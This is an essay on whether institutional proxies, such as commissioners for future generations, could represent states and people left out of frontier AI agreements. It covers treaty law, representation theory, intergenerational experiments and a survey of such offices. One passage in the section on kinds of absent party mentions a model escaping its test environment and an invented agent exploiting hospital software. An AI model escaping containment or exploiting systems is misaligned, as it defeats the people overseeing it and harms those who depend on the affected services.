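# Institutional proxies for absent stakeholders in international AI agreements

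## Who is left out of frontier AI agreements

An institutional proxy is a staffed public body that represents the interests of people who cannot do so themselves and has regular access to decision-makers. Wales's Future Generations Commissioner, for example, represents people not yet born. The idea matters for AI because a few governments and companies are now making agreements about the most capable AI systems, while most of the people who will live with the results have no say.

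A frontier AI agreement here means a commitment between governments, or between governments and companies, about the most capable AI systems. An absent stakeholder is a state or group of people that such an agreement affects but that had no part in making it. A non-signatory is a state that has not joined a given agreement, whether by choice or because it was not invited. A state can be both, but some non-signatories are not absent stakeholders. The United States and Britain, for example, both sent delegations to the Paris AI summit in February 2025 but declined to sign its declaration.

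### The agreements in late 2026

| Agreement | Who made it | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Declarations of the AI summits: Bletchley Park (2023), Seoul (2024), Paris (2025), New Delhi (2026) | 28 countries and the EU at Bletchley Park; more than 90 countries at New Delhi | Voluntary |
| Pax Silica, a supply-chain pact (December 2025) | The United States and invited partners | Political declaration |
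| US–China dialogue and incident channel (September 2026) | Two governments | Summit statements, not a treaty |
| White House accord (September 2026) | The US president and six companies | Voluntary |
| Shenzhen understandings (November 2026) | Two presidents | Leaders' understandings, not a treaty |

Nothing in the table is a treaty, which is typical of international AI governance. The legal scholar Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect*, calls international responses to AI "fragmented, unevenly representative, and overwhelmingly non-binding". The Council of Europe opened a binding AI convention for signature in 2024, but it is about human rights, democracy and the rule of law rather than the most capable systems specifically.

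The US–China channel has the fewest members and would matter most in an emergency. After Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in late September 2026, the two governments said they would set up a line for incidents involving AI and hold a dialogue on its risks and benefits. American officials use "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term for all AI, in the names of both. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the line or what each side would tell the other. The Chinese statement was one page long, and Wu (2026) found it light on details in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*.

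US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent worked on the US-China incident channel in talks before the summit, which also dealt with tariffs, coal and rare earths. The officials who would decide whom to warn about an AI emergency therefore came to the subject through a trade negotiation. Washington also does not want more participants. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, quotes Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, warning that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

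Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports the agreement, but nobody has spelled out what the guardrails are. The one specific understanding concerns weapons. According to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story published by AsiaOne, Bessent told CNBC that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the same interview, he also described the rule as covering "major military actions" and then the launch of a "major military operation". A single drone strike is a military decision but probably not a major operation, so the targeted country would care which version the presidents had in mind. Nine days later, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military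 AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. The two leaders expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

The White House accord of 29 September is a different sort of agreement, between one government and a group of companies. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) lists the executives at the meeting: Elon Musk of SpaceX, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sundar Pichai of Google and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. They promised four layers of oversight, including internal controls, independent audits and scrutiny by company boards. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Kanchwala (2026), in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence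 Accord*, reported that the accord creates no legally binding rules, although Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) says the White House is considering whether to give it legal force.

Domestic commitments by AI companies also belong in this discussion. Chesterman argues that a small number of private companies now make many of the important decisions about what to build, how quickly, with what safeguards and when to release it. If that is right, a promise by six firms about audits may help or harm a person in Lagos more than any declaration Nigeria's government has signed.

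The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips, critical minerals and energy for AI. Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain, Israel and Australia were among the first to sign, and India joined in February 2026. It barely qualifies as a frontier AI agreement because it covers supply chains rather than models, but whoever controls the supply of advanced chips strongly influences who can train a frontier model.

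The AI summits have the widest membership but agree on the least. Hickok, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits*, record that more than 90 countries signed the New Delhi declaration, including the United States and China. Its commitments are voluntary, and the signatories set up no way to track them. The summits also have no secretariat and no settled way of choosing the next host. In New Delhi that same week, American delegates announced "the rejection of global governance", in the words of the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). The US government has presumably concluded that the declaration will not constrain it.

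### The "N-2" complaint

The "N-2" countries are all those except the United States and China. In *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem*, published in the Brussels Times on the last day of the Washington visit, the economist García Herrero (2026) complains that the two powers discuss frontier AI with each other while the rest of the world "is not part of the conversation". Europe is her main example. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, endorsed slowing the pace of frontier development on 16 September, and eight EU member states backed a call at the UN General Assembly for control of frontier models. Neither had any visible effect on the summit, even though the EU's AI Act already provides for the tools a slowdown would need, which are model evaluation, incident reporting and capability thresholds. García Herrero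 expects the two powers to manage incidents between themselves, with an American-led club for allies and a Chinese-led club for the global South, built on the World AI Cooperation Organization that China founded in July 2026.

Her article is an opinion piece and the forecast is her own, but the September and November agreements fit it well. However, the label wrongly groups the other 191 UN members together. Japan and Singapore are outside the US–China channel but inside Pax Silica. The EU is outside both, yet it can still set conditions for any company that sells AI in its market. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) covers countries in Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and Oceania, and describes the EU as one of the powers that exclude them. In its account, EU rules spread abroad through the pull of the EU's market, and poorer countries conform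 to frameworks that often overlook their own priorities.

### Seven states in everything, 118 in nothing

*Governing AI for Humanity*, the September 2024 final report of the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI, counts the parties to seven prominent AI governance initiatives that the body chose from outside the UN system. Of the UN's 193 member states, seven took part in all of the initiatives, 68 in some, and 118 in none. Most of the 118 are in the global South. People who write about exclusion from AI governance nearly always cite the figures for states that took part in all or none.

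The two numbers are not equally informative. The sample consisted of the OECD's and the G20's AI principles, a declaration by the Global Partnership on AI, the drafting group for the Council of Europe convention, the Bletchley and Seoul declarations, and a statement by the ministers of the G7, the group of seven rich democracies. Only G7 countries could be party to a G7 statement. Seven was therefore the highest score the exercise could produce, and the seven states are, as Chesterman says, the members of the G7. (He was principal researcher for the advisory body when it drafted the report.)

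The figure of 118 excluded countries is stronger evidence, but the experts acknowledge in a footnote that it leaves out UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI and two 2024 General Assembly resolutions. Every UN member had a voice in the resolutions, so counting them would have reduced the figure to zero. The figure therefore measures exclusion from the smaller groups that wrote most of the early rules.

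The count of 118 states in none of the sampled initiatives is out of date for late 2026. In mid-2024, at most 75 states had joined any of them. More than 90 have now signed the New Delhi declaration, so at least 15 or so of the 118 must be among the signatories. All 193 states had a place at the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). But the newer agreements would leave out far more states by the same measure. The incident channel has two members, the accord includes only one government, and neither has a procedure for hearing from anyone else.

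### Three kinds of absent party

Counting states also misses people, since a state can be in the room while many of those it governs have nobody there.

The simplest case is a state, such as Kenya, with a working government that could represent itself immediately if it were admitted. Suppose an AI agent breaks out of a test in California and begins exploiting a flaw in software that hospitals use worldwide. American officials can call Beijing but have no agreed line to Nairobi, so Kenyan hospitals lose days in which they could have patched the flaw. The scenario is invented but plausible. García Herrero mentions a recent incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which a model under testing escaped its environment. Cyberattacks already cross borders without AI agents. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) cites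 EU figures of 11,079 incidents in the year to June 2024, of which 322 hit more than one member state. That is only about 3%, and the figures cover attacks of every kind, so they show little more than that attacks can cross borders. More generally, UNCTAD (2025), the UN's trade and development body, says that most developing countries have significant stakes in the future of AI but limited influence over its direction.

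People whose own government does not speak for them are a harder case. In Xinjiang, Chinese police have used a data system, the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, to flag Uyghurs and other Muslims for investigation, and Human Rights Watch reported in 2018 and 2019 that police had detained some of the people it flagged. China's government represents the country in AI talks with the US, but it is in no position to represent the people it is using this software on, and a bigger role for China would not help them. Stateless people, and dissidents in many other countries, have the same problem to varying degrees. Campaign groups sometimes speak up for them, but only when they are allowed to. At the New Delhi summit, the organisers gave civil society groups their own sessions but excluded them on the day the prime minister addressed heads of state and company executives. Hickok and colleagues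 write that the terms of inclusion "weren't negotiated; they were granted."

Frontier AI agreements also leave out people not yet born, who cannot object to a decision until decades after it is made. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, anyone can copy them and nobody can recall the copies. If governments agree on a threshold that allows the release of a model capable of helping someone make a dangerous pathogen, a child born in 2060 will live with those copies, and so will any government that child might vote for. Chesterman thinks the main gap in global AI governance is the lack of red lines around AI that people could not control or contain, which is the same worry on a larger scale.

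These groups need different remedies. Kenya needs its own seat and might fairly see a proxy as an excuse for not offering one. Uyghurs need a representative who is independent of the Chinese government. People not yet born can only be represented by a proxy, and they cannot choose it.

### What treaty law does for outsiders

International law offers limited help to states left out of a treaty. Under Article 34 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a "third state", meaning a state that is not party to it, without that state's consent. Under Article 35, an obligation arises only if the parties intend it and the third state expressly accepts it in writing. Under Article 36, a right arises if the parties intend to grant it, whether to one state, a group or all states, and the third state assents. The law presumes assent to a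 right until the state indicates otherwise, unless the treaty provides differently. A standard example of such a right comes from the 1888 convention that opened the Suez Canal to the ships of every nation.

The rule protects a state's legal position but does not shield it from the consequences of other states' agreements. In mid-November the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese firms rent computing power. A data centre in Malaysia could lose its best customers as a result, even though Malaysia had taken on no obligation. That measure was unilateral, but a similar clause in a US–China deal could have the same effect. Because the clause would put no obligation on Malaysia, Malaysia would have nothing to refuse.

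The Convention covers written agreements between states under international law. This excludes the White House accord, because its other parties are companies, and very probably excludes summit understandings too. The United States never ratified the Convention, though it accepts much of it as customary law. China acceded in 1997. Only states can be third states, so the consent requirement in Article 34 does not apply to Uyghurs or to people born in 2060.

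If Washington and Beijing ever turned their incident channel into a treaty, Article 36 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties would let them give every other state a right to receive warnings, without those states having to sign anything. But the two governments would still decide what counted as an incident, and no one else would be at the negotiations to argue for a wider definition.

An institutional proxy's job is to argue at that stage. It has its own staff, so it continues to exist between meetings, unlike the working groups that each summit host sets up afresh. It is a public body, which excludes campaign groups and companies that claim to speak for their users. It also has regular access, whereas petitioners get a hearing only when the host chooses to hear them. Finally, it speaks for people who cannot speak for themselves, so a state pressing its own case is not a proxy,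 whether it does so as an observer or as part of a bloc. For a country like Kenya, though, observer status or membership in a bloc may be better than having a proxy.

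## How to judge whether a proxy represents the absent

Whether Kenya would do better with a proxy or its own seat depends partly on what it takes to represent somebody, and political theorists have never agreed about that. Most of them start from Hanna Pitkin's *The Concept of Representation* (1967), in which she defines representing people as making them present in some sense although they are not literally there. Much of the argument since has been about what "in some sense" can mean.

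One way to judge whether a proxy represents the absent is to ask whether its acts count as theirs. In *Enfranchising the future*, a review of ways to represent people not yet born, Gonzalez-Ricoy and Rey (2019) point out that when Congress passes a law, we say the American people have acted through it. Guardians and advocates also work for somebody else's good, but we don't attribute a guardian's acts to the ward. On the traditional view, a representative's acts can be attributed to other people only if those acts roughly match the people's interests and the representative has a formal tie to them, through authorisation, accountability or both.

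Authorisation means that the represented, or someone entitled to act for them, choose their representative. It shows whether the representative holds the post legitimately, but, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* notes, it gives no standard for how well they do the job. Accountability means that the represented, or someone acting for them, can question, correct or remove their representative. The political theorist Jane Mansbridge distinguishes explaining one's decisions from facing punishment for them. US Supreme Court judges, for example, explain their decisions at length in written opinions, but voters cannot remove them.

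People born in 2060 cannot choose or dismiss a proxy today, and any explanation will reach them decades late. Taken strictly, the traditional view therefore rules out every proxy for future generations.

### Audiences, rules and claims

Andrew Rehfeld, another political theorist, proposed a looser account in 2006. A person becomes a representative when the relevant audience accepts them as standing for a group, whether or not the group had any say. The audience follows a rule that sets who is eligible, who selects among them and by what procedure. Rose (2024), in *Institutional Proxy Representatives of Future Generations*, illustrates this with Israel's former parliamentary commissioner for future generations. Candidates needed a relevant degree, five years' work in their field and two years out of politics. A public committee nominated at least two of them, and the Speaker of the Knesset,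 Israel's parliament, appointed one with the agreement of a parliamentary committee. Unborn Israelis took no part, but on Rehfeld's account the commissioner represented them because the Knesset accepted the commissioner as their representative.

Recognition by an audience explains well how unelected spokespeople come to matter, but it is a poor guide to whether they should. In an example from Gonzalez-Ricoy and Rey, the international community recognises whoever controls a country's military as that country's representative. By that rule, Beijing speaks for the Uyghurs. Likewise, if the audience for an AI agreement is the governments making it, Washington and Beijing could name one of their own retired diplomats "envoy for the non-signatories", and the envoy would represent 191 states because those two governments said so.

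Rehfeld was defining representation, not approving every instance of it. Someone designing a proxy needs more than a definition. The philosopher Anja Karnein argues that the audience's rule must also respect norms about how representatives relate to the people they represent. In the 2015 Urgenda climate case, for instance, a Dutch court decided whether the Urgenda Foundation could speak for future people by looking at its statutes, which commit it to working for a more sustainable society.

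Saward (2006), in *The Representative Claim*, treats representation as a claim that audiences accept, reject or ignore, never as an accomplished fact. The claim has five parts. A maker presents a subject to an audience as standing for an object, which is a picture of the people represented. The people themselves are the referent.

If governments appoint a commissioner for future generations to an AI forum, the governments are the maker, the commissioner is the subject and the negotiators are the audience. The object might be descendants who fear engineered pandemics. A rival could instead portray them as patients still waiting for cures because their grandparents regulated too cautiously. The referent is the actual population of 2060, which will probably not closely match either portrait.

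For Saward, any picture a representative gives of the people represented is partial, so it matters whether they can dispute it. Future generations can't, and Rose uses the word "proxy" because nobody can consult them and a representative has only a constructed version of their interests to work from. Kenya, however, could quickly dispute a proxy's account of its interests.

Saward, in *What's going on in representation?*, gives the example of the singer Bono, who said in 2004 that he represented many voiceless people in Africa, and added, "They haven't asked me to represent them." Saward asks whether a claim like this silences the people it describes or draws attention to needs that would otherwise go unnoticed, and suspects it may do both. The answer depends on whether the people described can make counter-claims, and an institution's designers can give them a way to do so.

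### Why anyone should count the absent

Gonzalez-Ricoy and Rey identify two arguments for representing future people, one of which is based on justice. If the living owe their descendants fair treatment, and election cycles and uncertainty about the future lead governments to treat them unfairly, a representative may help. The proxy is then a means to justice, and a better means, such as a strict liability rule for AI developers, could replace it.

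The other case, from democratic legitimacy, rests on the all-affected principle, which holds that decision makers should count the interests of everyone their decisions affect. On this argument, future people should have a hearing even if it changes nothing. Someone who cares about justice should therefore judge a proxy mainly by its results, but legitimacy is a reason to look at its access as well.

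Much depends on what "affects" means. The political theorist Ludvig Beckman considers a narrow, legal sense, in which a decision affects only the people it binds. Future people would then have no claim, because present policies do not legally bind them. Nor would non-signatories, whom a treaty cannot bind without their consent. Malaysia, for example, would not count as affected even if its data centres lost their best customers because of a clause in a treaty it had not signed. Most writers prefer a causal reading, which is surely right for AI, because outsiders fear cyberattacks and pathogens rather than legal duties.

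On the causal reading, however, a frontier AI agreement could affect all eight billion people alive and everybody born later. If each of them had a right to take part, nobody could ever conclude an agreement. The principle can work only as a requirement to count their interests, presumably with more weight for people who have more at stake. A proxy can help meet that requirement without having a vote.

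### Three objections about people who do not exist yet

The most direct objection to representing future people is that people who don't exist have no rights, so nobody can owe them anything. One standard reply is that future people will have rights when they exist, and those rights can limit what we may do now. The other is that there can be duties that correspond to nobody's right. I find the first reply sufficient.

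A builder who fits a faulty boiler in a school in 2026 cannot excuse an explosion in 2045 by pointing out that the pupils had not been born when he fitted it.

The non-identity problem, which the philosopher Derek Parfit made famous in 1984, is harder. Suppose governments choose a loose threshold over a strict one for releasing the weights of powerful models. The economy then develops differently, so people take different jobs, meet different partners and have children at different times. A child conceived even a month later comes from a different egg and sperm and is a different person, so after a few generations hardly anyone alive would have existed under the strict threshold. In 2100 a woman falls ill from a pathogen that somebody designed with one of the released models. She cannot complain that the loose threshold made her worse off, because she would never have lived under the strict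 one. If her life is still worth living, it is hard to say whom the decision harmed.

A policy can change which people are born, so the people it leaves badly off might never have existed without it. Many philosophers reject the conclusion that such a policy harms nobody. Some say a policy can be worse because it leads to sicker people, even if no individual would have been healthier without it. Others say a policy can wrong people by leaving them in a condition that nobody should have to live in. A proxy does not have to settle this dispute. A member of parliament represents whoever lives in her constituency, including people who moved there only because of a housing estate she voted for. In the same way, a commissioner can speak for whoever is alive in 2100. The puzzle does rule out some arguments, such as the claim that a clause will make particular future children worse off than they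 would otherwise have been. It also matters less for the next few decades, because most of the people an AI agreement will affect in that time are already alive.

The objection that we do not know what future people will want is partly right. Defenders of representation reply that some interests are predictable, since people will need food and health and will want their human rights respected. Some add an interest in autonomy, but Karnein finds this troublesome because respecting people's autonomy usually means deferring to their preferences, which we do not yet know. Future people will also disagree, both within and between generations.

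A proxy can speak with confidence on some questions about AI and hardly at all on others. We can safely assume that people in 2060 would rather not face an engineered pandemic. They would very likely also want to be able to reverse our mistakes, which is a reason to object to releasing the weights of dangerous models, since nobody can recall them. A proxy has much less basis for saying how fast future people would want companies to develop AI. Slower progress might spare them a disaster or deprive them of a cure, and a commissioner who claims to know which pace they would choose is probably reporting a personal opinion.

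Karnein sees a serious danger that, without authorisation or accountability and with so much uncertainty, representatives can use "future generations" as cover for their own agendas. Theorists have offered substitutes for authorisation and accountability. A representative may share interests with the represented, or may be independent and expert enough to act as they would in similar circumstances. Ruth Grant and Robert Keohane list seven ways to constrain international bodies without elections, including courts, budgets, supervision by other organisations, peer criticism and concern for reputation. These all help, but living people control every one of them. A government that can cut a commissioner's budget for bad work can also cut it for an embarrassing report. The objection about authorisation and accountability therefore stands, and good design can only limit the damage.

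### Excluded states can choose their own spokesperson

None of this applies to a state that the signatories have left out. Kenya, for example, has a government that knows what it wants and can appoint and recall its own ambassadors. If the parties to an AI agreement appoint a proxy for Kenya without asking, they take over a choice that Kenya could make itself, so the appointment needs a special justification.

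A proxy that the absent states have not authorised can sometimes be justified. In an emergency there may be no time to consult 191 governments, and an official whose job is to ask who else needs to know would be better than nobody. The signatories may also refuse to admit anyone else, in which case a proxy could be the best arrangement available. Even then, the excluded states should be able to nominate the proxy, disown its statements and replace it, and the arrangement should end when they get seats. If they agree to all this in advance, they have authorised the proxy, which removes most of the difficulty.

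People persecuted by their own government are an intermediate case. Uyghurs, for example, already exist and have views, so a proxy should not guess at them. But those in Xinjiang cannot safely authorise anyone to speak for them, so a proxy would have to rely heavily on exile organisations, whose claims to represent people at home are also open to dispute. The proxy should not need China's consent, since Beijing would never give it.

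Future people in excluded countries are absent both because they aren't born yet and because their countries aren't part of the agreement. The experiments in *Ingroup favoritism and outgroup derogation in intergenerational cooperation* suggest that a proxy from a signatory state might neglect them. In one experiment comparing Japan and China, with 1,781 participants, people were more willing to give up money when later members of their own nation would benefit, and more selfish when the benefit would go to the other nation. An office in Washington for "future generations" may therefore focus mostly on future Americans.

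### The case against weak proxies

Some critics of proxies would say that a weak one is worse than none, because it makes exclusion look acceptable. Saward gives grounds for this worry, arguing that a claim to represent people can silence them, take over their voice and reinforce their absence from politics, and that elites with good access to institutions can use it as a weapon. A government that wanted to keep African states out of AI talks could point to the envoy who already speaks for them.

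Saward's reply is that people who appear in somebody's claim are at least "on the map" and can use that position to object. This works for Kenya if its objections reach the negotiators, but not for the unborn, who cannot object. But a proxy for the unborn does not take a seat that they could otherwise fill, so the worst it can do is help negotiators defend a bad decision by saying "we consulted the commissioner".

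The objection to using a proxy is strongest when excluded states have a realistic chance of admission and the proxy would reduce the pressure to admit them. When they have no such chance, it makes more sense to compare a weak proxy with no representation at all.

Some evidence suggests that a sympathetic hearing can change very little. Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026) gave 1,654 American parents either a factual climate report or an AI-written letter from a person in the future, which in one version claimed to come from their own child. The letters increased empathy for future generations but had no detectable effect on support for climate policy or donations to an environmental charity. Unlike a letter, a standing proxy can keep raising the same complaint. The complaint is harder to ignore if decision-makers have a duty to respond, meaning they must answer a recommendation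 in writing and justify any departure from it.

### Experiments with a spokesperson for the future

Economists in Japan have tested whether it helps to have someone present who speaks for later generations. The idea came from Tatsuyoshi Saijo, who called it a "Ministry of the Future". In *Future Design*, Saijo (2019) recalls a colleague replying that the Iroquois already made such decisions from the perspective of the seventh generation to come.

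In *Negotiating with the future*, Kamijo, Komiya and colleagues (2016) ran the original experiment with students at Kochi University of Technology. Three students formed a "generation", and five generations formed a chain. Each generation had ten minutes to choose between two sums of money to share. The first could take 3,600 yen or 2,700 yen. If it took the larger sum, the next generation's two sums each fell by 900 yen. If it took the smaller one, they stayed the same. If the first four generations all took the larger sum, the fifth would have to choose between nothing and a loss.

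In seven of the twelve chains, one student in each generation drew a card instructing them to negotiate on behalf of later generations. These students had no financial reason to do so, because they shared the same pot as the other two members of their group. Of the generations with a spokesperson, 21 of 35 (60%) chose the sustainable option, compared with 7 of 25 (28%) without one. The other members seem to have shifted too. Among those whose final opinion was clear, 36 of 67 (54%) in groups with a spokesperson favoured the sustainable option, compared with 21 of 75 (28%) in groups without one.

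The data also show that proxies can fail the groups they are supposed to represent. Of the 33 spokespeople who expressed a final opinion, 10 favoured the option that took money from those groups. Only one of the seven chains with spokespeople got through all five generations without anybody taking the larger sum.

The sample was also small. Each generation could see its predecessors' choices on a whiteboard, so the 60 decisions were not independent and are more safely treated as 12 chains. Chains with spokespeople averaged 3 sustainable choices out of 5, and the others averaged 1.4. Kamijo and colleagues warn that Japanese students taking instructions from professors may have felt pressure to play the part, and that participants could see the later groups in the waiting room. The student with the card was also one of three people who had to agree, whereas most proxies in real institutions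 have no vote.

The effect disappeared in Dhaka, Bangladesh. Shahrier, Kotani and Saijo (2023), in *Intergenerational sustainability dilemma and a potential resolution*, describe a similar game with 396 residents from many occupations. In some groups, one member served as "minister of future". Other groups had no minister, and all three members first discussed what they would ask for if they were the next generation. They then made the real choice as themselves, and voted anonymously if the two answers differed.

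| Experiment | Arrangement | Groups choosing the sustainable option |
|---|---|---|
| Kochi students | No spokesperson | 28% |
| Kochi students | One spokesperson | 60% |
| Dhaka residents | No spokesperson | 31% |
| Dhaka residents | One spokesperson | 29% |
| Dhaka residents | Everyone first takes the next generation's side | 81% |

Shahrier and colleagues think the explanation lies in the participants. A standard test of how people divide money with a stranger classified about 77% of the Dhaka players as selfish or competitive and roughly 60% of the Kochi students as generous. Their explanation is plausible, although in Kochi the spokesperson made the most difference in groups that included less generous members. The 81% result also needs some caution, because the researchers ran those sessions more than a year after the others.

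Later studies have had mixed results. *The impact of imaginary future generations on the preference for carbon tax* (Kuo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that asking Taiwanese survey respondents to imagine themselves as a future generation raised the probability of choosing a carbon tax by 11%, but nobody in the survey had to pay the tax. The paper also cites a study in which the same technique did not make people more willing to donate to environmental groups, and reports that a spokesperson had a significant effect in rural Bangladesh. *Intergenerational sustainability is enhanced by taking the perspective of future generations* (Shahen, Kotani and Saijo, 2021) found that people playing alone also made more sustainable choices when they took the next generation's side before choosing.

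None of these experiments involved diplomats, who may behave more like the Dhaka players than the Kochi students because their job is to secure an advantage for their own country. A lone spokesperson might not sway them. A proxy might be more effective if it made the negotiators argue the absent party's case themselves, for example by requiring them to explain in writing how people in Nairobi would see a clause.

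### Six questions to ask of any proxy

The answers to these questions do not add up to a score. A large budget and good access do not make a proxy the representative of excluded states that neither chose it nor can dismiss it. For people not yet born, the answers on authorisation and removal can only be second-best, so the other four questions matter more.

1. Who authorised it? For excluded states, the answer should be the states themselves. For future people, somebody living has to make the appointment, and it should preferably not be the officials whose decisions the proxy will review.

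2. Who can remove it? A state should be able to withdraw its mandate whenever it likes. A commissioner for future generations should be removable for misconduct but not for unwelcome advice.

3. What does it know? A proxy needs to know what the absent want, by asking them where that is possible. It also needs the facts. If it sees only the published text of an AI agreement and none of the test results behind it, it cannot tell whether a safety threshold protects anyone.

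4. When is it heard? Advice is most useful while negotiators are still deciding what to discuss. By the time there is a final draft, they have usually made their trades and will be reluctant to reopen them.

5. What can it compel? Many proxies can only publish opinions. Rose, who found 25 proxies for future generations in liberal democracies, counts three powers as hard ones: a duty to respond, a suspensive veto (the power to delay a decision but not to block it for good) and the right to go to court.

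6. Can those it criticises abolish it? Legal entrenchment, meaning how hard it is to abolish or weaken a body, ranges from no legal basis at all to a place in the constitution. But a government may not need to change the law. In both Israel and France, the posts for future generations stayed on the books for years after the authorities stopped filling them, so it is also worth asking who controls the appointments and the money.

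## Setting up an office for future generations: powers, legal footing and survival

Governments have been setting up offices for future generations since 1993, so there is now a record of which designs last. Rose, a political scientist, counted 25 such proxies in liberal democracies by searching the 84 countries and territories that Freedom House, an American organisation that grades political freedom, rated "free" in 2022. He used laws, official websites and reports in English, French or German. He looked for national bodies but made an exception for Wales, whose commissioner has "future generations" in the title. Of the 25 proxies, 22 are European. The languages he used may explain some of that, although Rose believes that the United States, Australia, Italy, Spain and Poland have never had a national proxy.

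Rose listed only bodies that had regular access to a government or parliament, people in post and a remit across policy areas. Councils for sustainable development were borderline, and he included those whose main documents give the needs of future people at least as much weight as those of the living.

The phrase "across policy areas" excludes a climate council and would also exclude an office attached to a single AI agreement. Rose reasons that any decision may affect future people, so their representative should be free to choose its subjects. An office with a narrower brief could still represent them on AI, but none of the 25 worked that way, and their lessons apply only roughly.

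The first four proxies opened in 1993, the year after the Rio Earth Summit. Sixteen of the 25 were still operating in 2022, and the other nine had closed after an average of about nine years.

### Who sits on it

Rose sorts the proxies by the rules for choosing their members.

| Type | Members | Found | Operating in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent guardian | Experts, who usually may not hold political office at the same time | 9 | 4 |
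| Internal advisory body | Members of parliament or senior officials | 6 | 4 |
| Stakeholder council | Delegates from business, unions, campaign groups, universities and usually government | 10 | 8 |

Finland's Committee for the Future is a parliamentary committee of 17 MPs who discuss how the country might look in 20 to 50 years and send their views to other committees. They have better access to law-making than outside experts do. But they need today's voters to re-elect them, which gives them a reason to side with those voters when the voters' interests clash with their grandchildren's.

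Belgium's Federal Council for Sustainable Development is a stakeholder council with 24 voting members. Employers and unions have six seats each, together half the votes, and youth organisations have two. Every delegate has a mandate from an existing organisation rather than from future generations. Rose suggests that councils like this last because they have roots in many parts of society. Another possibility is that they rarely threaten anyone, since the groups with the most to lose already have seats. An equivalent council for the White House accord would presumably give seats to the six companies that signed it.

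The terms of appointment determine how independent a guardian can be. In Israel, a six-person panel proposed candidates for commissioner. Three of its members sat in the Knesset, and a Knesset committee chose the other three, who had to be academics. The Speaker could reappoint the commissioner after five years, so a commissioner who wanted a second term had a reason not to displease the Speaker. The Welsh commissioner serves a single seven-year term, which removes that incentive.

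Hungary requires a two-thirds vote in parliament to elect a candidate, which normally forces parties to agree on one. The rule doesn't force agreement when one side alone holds two-thirds of the seats, as the governing parties did when they rewrote the constitution in 2011.

### What it can do

Most proxies can speak, and few can make anyone answer. The data that Rose published with the survey give these totals:

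| Instrument | Proxies that had it (of 25) |
|---|---|
| Advice and research | 25 |
| Publicity and networking | 24 |
| Recommendations on its own initiative | 22 |
| Monitoring of laws and policies | 16 |
| Access to undisclosed information | 5 |
| Proposing laws | 4 |
| Handling complaints from citizens | 2 |
| Suspensive veto | 1 |
| Right to sue | 1 |

Only four proxies ever had what Rose calls hard power, meaning an instrument that the other side cannot simply ignore. They were the Belgian council, the Welsh commissioner, Israel's commissioner and Hungary's first ombudsman.

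Under a 1997 law, the Belgian government must state its reasons when it departs from one of the council's recommendations. Luxembourg has a very similar council, but its government has no such duty. The duty does not stop the Belgian government from rejecting a recommendation, but it produces a written argument that opposition parties and journalists can test. The government can still reply with boilerplate. Rose's survey records what each body is allowed to do, not what it achieved, so it does not show whether Belgium's council has more influence on its government than Luxembourg's does. The Belgian council issued 15 recommendations in 2022, on subjects from pesticides to how easy products are to repair.

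Israel's commissioner had a suspensive veto in practice, because committees had to give him time to prepare before they debated a bill. The power to delay is strongest when the other side has a deadline. Leaders announce summit dates months ahead, so a two-week delay in the week before a summit could be nearly as strong as an outright veto. Governments would therefore probably resist giving anyone such a power.

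Hungary's ombudsman could go to court. A lawsuit needs a court with jurisdiction and a rule for the judge to apply, which in Hungary was the constitutional right to a healthy environment. The AI agreements made so far in 2026 are voluntary, so a proxy with the same power to sue would have almost nothing to enforce.

For AI, access to information may matter more than the right to sue, though Rose does not count it as hard power. Israel's commissioner could demand documents from any body that the State Comptroller, the public auditor, inspects. A minister could refuse if disclosure might endanger state security, foreign relations or public safety, but still had to release any harmless part. An agreement with another government about dangerous AI models touches all three exceptions, so a proxy with the Israeli wording would probably see little beyond what was announced publicly.

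### When it comes in

Rose divides policy-making into five stages: agenda-setting, drafting, adoption, implementation and evaluation. All 25 proxies had access to agenda-setting, 11 to drafting, 18 to implementation and 10 to evaluation. Only Israel's commissioner could affect adoption.

Even the agenda-setting figure overstates proxies' influence, because a proxy qualifies by publishing a report on a future problem, and negotiators can leave that report unread. Far more proxies have access to government (24) than to parliament (8), and one, Hungary's ombudsman, had access to the courts.

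The same ombudsman helped prepare Hungary's position on international environmental agreements and on environmental matters in the EU. Of Rose's examples, this comes closest to a proxy working on a treaty. But it depended on the Hungarian government itself taking part in the negotiations, so an office of this kind cannot help people whose government is not invited.

### How firmly the law protects it

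Sorting all 25 proxies in Rose's data by their strongest legal basis only partly supports the idea that a strong legal basis makes an office harder to close.

| Strongest legal basis | Found | Operating in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 1 |
| Government order, by-law or parliamentary rules | 11 | 8 |
| Act of parliament | 8 | 6 |
| Constitution | 2 | 1 |

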